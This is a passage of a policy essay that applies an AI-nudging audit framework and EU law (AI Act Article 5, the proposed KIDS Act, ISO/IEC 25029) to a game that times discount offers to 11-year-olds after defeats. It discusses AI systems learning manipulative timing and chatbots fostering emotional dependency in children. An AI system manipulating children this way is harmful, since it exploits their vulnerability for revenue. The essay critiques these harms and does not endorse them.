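Most of the 94 questions are about whether the company has procedures, not whether children are better off. Under question 1.4, for example, the auditor judges the company's reasons for its ethical decisions "not ethically but procedurally". A company with an ethics committee, regular training and an organized catalogue of nudges could answer most of the questions well even if 100 children were still paying $80 a month.

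There are good reasons to check procedures, though. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that auditors should examine the process as well as the product. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, whose safety nobody can judge from the end result alone. The game's offers change as the system learns, so test results could be out of date within days, but a working procedure for finding outliers would still be useful.

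The same paper warns of "safety-washing", in which a company uses an audit to look safe, and insists that it must be possible to fail an audit. A company can fail ForHumanity's criteria, because it either complies with each of them or does not, but it cannot fail Ganapini and Panai's framework, which has no scoring scheme.

Adding a pass mark would create a different problem. Manheim and colleagues point out that numerical limits tend to become targets. If a game failed whenever a child spent more than $50 a month, the company would have a reason to get as many children as possible to spend $49. They prefer adaptable principles and propose a standing board to keep audit standards up to date. They also distinguish between reporting facts and setting requirements, which suggests that an audit without a pass mark could still be worthwhile. For that, the auditor would have to publish that 100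 children spend $80 each and that the offers follow defeats, even if the company switched the offers off during the audit. The white paper has no rule about publishing the auditor's findings, and adding one is more urgent than adding a score.

Two auditors might also interpret the same answers differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests checking an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would be an easy first test of a framework that nobody has tried yet.

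### The price of generality

Ganapini and Panai expect their audit to generalise because they do not tie it to one technology. If the company replaced its offer system with a chatbot that comforted the boy and then recommended a shield, there would still be an agent, a receiver and an action, and most of the questions would still apply. Manheim and colleagues give this argument some support by noting that ChatGPT's underlying models and the ways of using it changed so much within about a year that an audit standard written for its first version would have been inadequate.

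But none of the 94 questions mentions purchases or spending limits, even though Ganapini and Panai recommend spending limits for games. An auditor could finish the list without asking how much any child had paid. Some questions, such as how many possible receivers an action can affect, are so general that it is hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. A short supplement for each type of product would solve much of these problems. For games, it could cover spending per child, refunds, and what happens on screen after a defeat.

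### Protecting children without profiling them

The company has to know that the boy is 11 to protect him. Under questions 15.4 to 15.6, it also has to assess whether players belong to protected categories, how much they understand and how well they handle the language. Yet under question 20.20, it should not profile children by default. The company could use a record that a player reads poorly to simplify its messages, or to find the children least likely to understand an offer.

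Ganapini and Panai admit that these checks involve a trade-off between the personal data collected and the purpose of using it, and they call for strict custody of the data and for the ethics committee to be involved. Relying on age alone would require less data, but Wang and colleagues consider simple age categories inadequate because children of the same age differ widely in ability and maturity. Levinzon (2026) points out in *The EU KIDS Act Could Put Young Gamers' Privacy at Risk* that multiplayer platforms already hold voice communications, friend lists and purchases, and that adding identity data for age checks would make a breach more harmful. Levinzon co-founded a VPN company with a commercial interest in the subject, but the point still holds.

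The conflict is less severe for some safeguards than for others. The company could find its 100 biggest spenders from billing records it already keeps, and it could stop making offers to all players after defeats without knowing anyone's age. It could also store "under 13" instead of a date of birth and keep that record out of the system that times the offers. Assessing each child's understanding is harder to justify because it creates sensitive new data, and the company could instead test its messages on a small group of children whose parents have agreed.

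## Third case: the EU ban on manipulative AI and the rules around it

Ganapini and Panai say little about the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote. They quote the 2021 draft's ban on "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and complain about the lack of clear guidance on how such techniques affect children. They don't quote the draft's separate ban on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, which fits their subject better. They admit that their approach may seem to compete with existing laws on privacy and consumer protection, but they want the audit to go beyond legal compliance.

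Only question 7.1 deals directly with AI law. The auditor determines whether the company complies by checking the result of another independent audit. The white paper doesn't describe that audit, so the legal test itself falls outside the 94 questions.

### What the Act bans

Article 5 of the adopted Act, dated June 2024, has two bans that matter for nudging. They apply to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.

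Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, under certain conditions. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

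Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Again, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The draft ban was narrower than the final one in some ways. It covered subliminal techniques but not manipulative or deceptive ones, and it required that the system distort behaviour on purpose. As Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, a distorting effect is now enough. Both changes make the ban more likely to cover AI-nudging, since most nudges are visible and some have no designer. The draft also mentioned only physical and psychological harm, whereas the preamble to the final Act adds harm to financial interests, which matters for games.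 However, the final Act requires the harm to be "significant", which the draft did not.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on enforcing them have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). When the Commission issued that report in May 2026, member states were still designating the authorities responsible.

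### The Commission's guidelines on children

Some of the guidance that Ganapini and Panai found lacking now exists. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) announced it on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case needs its own assessment.

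One of the guidelines' examples is an AI toy that encourages a child to attempt increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, for virtual rewards. Another, which Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* describes, is a game that uses AI to monitor children's behaviour and give them personalised rewards in addictive loops. The game is close to the white paper's second case, because the system learns what keeps each child playing.

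According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, exploitation means using a vulnerability in a way that harms the group concerned. Taking account of a child's age is therefore not in itself exploitation. For example, a reading app that gives seven-year-olds shorter sentences adapts to their age without harming them.

The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports that persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the AI system's objectives and functioning have to be explained. The white paper's red light would not meet this requirement, because it shows a child that a nudge is under way but not what the nudge is for. A fuller notice might read: "We are showing you this offer because you just lost, and players who have just lost buy more." Even that might not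 make the offer lawful for an 11-year-old, since Article 5(1)(b) can apply even when the company has hidden nothing.

### One nudge under both tests

The fighting game from the second case, which offers 11-year-olds a discount just after they lose, can serve as a test. Its 100 biggest spenders each pay $80 a month with the offers on, and $20 if the company switches them off as an experiment.

| | Article 5 | The audit |
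|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive; or any exploitation of vulnerability due to age | Any mechanism that influences the child's decision |
| Intention or effect | Either is enough | Neither has to be shown; question 19.8 covers unintended nudges |
| Distortion of behaviour | Must be material | No proof needed; question 19.7 asks whether the company measures how nudges perform |
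| Harm | Significant, and actual or reasonably likely | Any nudge against the child's best interests is a concern (20.22, 20.23) |
| Outcome | A fine or an order to stop | Findings without a pass mark |

The offer is plainly visible and the discount is real, so it is neither subliminal nor deceptive. An authority could call the timing manipulative under Article 5(1)(a), but Article 5(1)(b) looks easier to apply because it doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The authority would still have to connect the weakness to age. Adults may also buy things when they are frustrated, and if they respond to the offers as often as children do, the company could argue that the offers exploit frustration at losing rather than age. That argument fails if 11-year-olds respond three times as often as adults. The company can settle this with its own data if it knows its players'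 ages.

The company's experiment is good evidence that the offers change behaviour. The law may not require evidence that strong, since Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the guidelines call for a plausible or reasonably likely causal link. But every successful advertisement changes behaviour, and the Act's preamble says that common, lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The guidelines use a test from EU consumer law, under which influence becomes distortion when a practice appreciably impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The boy knows the price of the shield but does not know that the system waited for him to lose before offering it.

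Harm is the hardest condition to meet. The offers cost each of these players about $60 a month, or $720 a year if the effect lasts. That is a lot of money for a child, but the ban is meant for the worst uses of AI, so an authority might hesitate to call the loss significant harm. The preamble helps somewhat by including harms that accumulate over time, so the authority could consider the whole year and not just one shield. The case would be stronger if the system had also learned to give the boy a surprise reward whenever he was about to log off, and he was losing two hours' sleep on school nights, because that would closely resemble the game in the guidelines.

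As it stands, the discount probably escapes the ban but conflicts with the audit's best interests criterion. Leiser would see this as a defect of the Act. In *Deceptive Design and Minors*, a report on Dutch and EU law, Leiser considers the thresholds in both bans very high and doubts that they can deal with subtle manipulation that adapts to each child in real time. But there is a case for a high threshold, because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a company should not risk that over an ordinary sale.

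For small companies, however, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. If the fighting game is its maker's only product, turnover is $240,000 a year and the maximum fine is $16,800. The offers after defeats bring in about $72,000 a year from the 100 players. An authority could also order the company to withdraw the system, which would probably deter the company more than the fine.

### When nobody designed the nudge

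The designers wrote the discounts, but the system determined when to offer them. Article 5(1)(a) covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so a company could argue that it had no such purpose. DLA Piper reads the guidelines as rejecting this defence, because they require only that the AI system deploy the techniques, not that a human intended to deceive. Under the preamble, the provider or user also need not have intended significant harm.

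The defence is even weaker under Article 5(1)(b), which omits the word "purposefully" and under which an effect is enough. The bans are therefore better read as covering a nudge that nobody designed, if it meets the other conditions. The Court of Justice could still give "purposefully" more weight than the Commission does, so an authority with a case about children would be safer relying on Article 5(1)(b).

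According to the preamble, however, an authority may not presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company cannot control. This exception would cover a boy who buys a shield because his classmates tease him about losing, but not one who buys it because of timing that the company's own system learned while optimising for its revenue target.

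### Whether the audit could supply proof

Ganapini told Pondering AI that the Act's ban on manipulation is hard to apply because somebody has to show that the company used manipulative techniques. She said it was too early to tell whether the law "has teeth", and that this would depend on how the EU put it into practice.

The audit's records would help with some of this. The auditor looks for performance indicators under question 19.7, and an indicator such as "purchases per offer shown" would be evidence of the system's objective. The catalogue of nudges (19.4) and the code (19.5 and 19.6) would show which decisions the company left to the system. An assessment of unintended nudges under question 19.8 could be the most revealing document. If it recorded in March that offers cluster after defeats, and the offers were still running in September, the company could hardly claim it didn't know.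 The company's anomaly procedures (headings 12 to 14) would show whether anyone was supposed to respond.

These records matter more because the Act does not require them in this case. Its duty to log events applies to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and a system that times discounts in a game is not on the list. An authority can order a company to hand over documents, but it will get these records only if the company kept them.

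A catalogue of twelve discounts still cannot show what the boy would have done without them. To establish that, an authority needs logs and ideally a comparison group, but the white paper does not say how long a company should keep its logs. The company's data also does not record harm to sleep or schoolwork.

A company that carefully answers question 19.8 creates evidence against itself, while one that never investigates can say it did not know. As long as the audit is voluntary, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise against it. Leiser recommends mandatory algorithm audits that check specifically for manipulative techniques. This would remove the advantage of not investigating, at least if authorities treated missing records as a failure in their own right.

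### Other laws, and a proposal on chatbots

An authority can sometimes act under other EU rules without proving a breach of Article 5. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which the white paper cites, bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something. If the discount came with the words "Buy your shield now!", the company might have broken that rule, and the authority would not need to show significant harm. For social media, the Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces and requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their algorithms create.

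The European Commission relied partly on these laws when it decided in May 2026 not to propose new bans on dark patterns and addictive design. It argued that Article 5 already covers the most harmful cases, and promised to monitor the rest closely. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because nobody had enough experience with it yet, which is a reason to wait but not evidence that the bans work.

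Four months later, on 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which Roeingh (2026) analyses in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Article 14 of the proposal covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, keep monitoring them afterwards. If a chatbot is part of a game or social network, the company could not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and would have to make opting out easy.

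It is only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text before it can become law.

Article 14 targets designs likely to create dependency and, unlike Article 5, does not require the authority to prove a distorted decision as well. It also covers harm that builds up slowly. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message looks kind, but after some months she may rely on the chatbot at the expense of her friends. Question 18.1 of the white paper, on how far users can perceive the system's behaviour as human, could help an auditor notice part of this. Ganapini and Panai expect children to trust a human-like interface more and to become easier to nudge.

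The line between comfort and dependency is much less clear. Roeingh suggests some warning signs, such as a chatbot that acts upset when the child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable, but notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models. As with the nudge without a designer, training can make a chatbot agreeable and empathic even if nobody added a "friendship" feature.

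The proposal would also bar chatbots by default from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The white paper's question about turning profiling off by default has a similar aim. The safety exception is necessary because a chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts could miss a serious warning the next day. But to apply the exception, the provider has to keep at least some of the child's most sensitive disclosures, and someone has to decide which ones qualify.

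### Standards for AI-enhanced nudging

Technical standards could supply procedures that the laws don't specify, and Panai has worked on such standards. According to the white paper, he was co-convenor on AI-enhanced nudging at CEN-CENELEC, which brings together two European standards bodies. StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* also lists his proposals for requirements and ethical guidelines on AI nudging, particularly for vulnerable groups. In their acknowledgements, Ganapini and Panai thank Laurence Devillers, a French computer scientist, for sharing part of their work with the European working group.

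The first European project was deleted on 24 October 2022, according to Genorma's *AI-enhanced nudging*, although the white paper still described the work as under way six months later. The project's scope stated that such nudges operate at a very fine level of detail and are difficult to regulate by "hard law". According to a proposal page at BSI, the British standards body, the project's supporters instead wanted companies to assess their own risks before releasing a system, and monitoring to continue after release.

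The work restarted at the international level. ISO and IEC began a project on 20 April 2024, and a parallel European project followed on 4 December under the same working group as before, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The resulting document, ISO/IEC 25029, became a Draft International Standard on 10 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging*. In Germany, the public could comment on the European version from 3 July to 3 September 2026 and on the ISO/IEC version until 7 September. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* lists the document as a draft in the enquiry phase, in which national members comment and vote. The committee must address their comments before it can publish a standard.

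The full draft is for sale, but DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the draft's table of contents public. The contents include terms for vulnerability, a process for detecting nudges, an ethical risk assessment, and sections on monitoring and mitigation. One section covers a "threshold of ethical neutrality" and another covers a declaration of that neutrality. If the threshold is precise, it would give auditors the pass mark that the white paper lacks. The illustrated examples include discount coupons, delivery costs, privacy settings and account deletion, but none of their titles mentions children or games.

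Some of this resembles the white paper, which also makes neutrality the goal and describes nudges in terms of information. The similarity could come from the white paper, the European group's own earlier texts, or Floridi, whose philosophy Panai draws on. There is no direct evidence that the white paper influenced the draft.

Ganapini and Panai mention one other project, IEEE P7008, from an engineering association. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* describes it as a set of definitions meant to help ethicists and engineers work together to design systems that nudge, with attention to cultural differences between users. IEEE P7008 was still a draft in August 2026.

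Neither standard would protect a company from the ban. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can be presumed to meet the rules for high-risk systems or general-purpose models, but this presumption does not cover the ban in Article 5. The maker of the fighting game could sign a declaration of ethical neutrality and still lose a case over its discounts, perhaps because of the monitoring records it kept to support the declaration.
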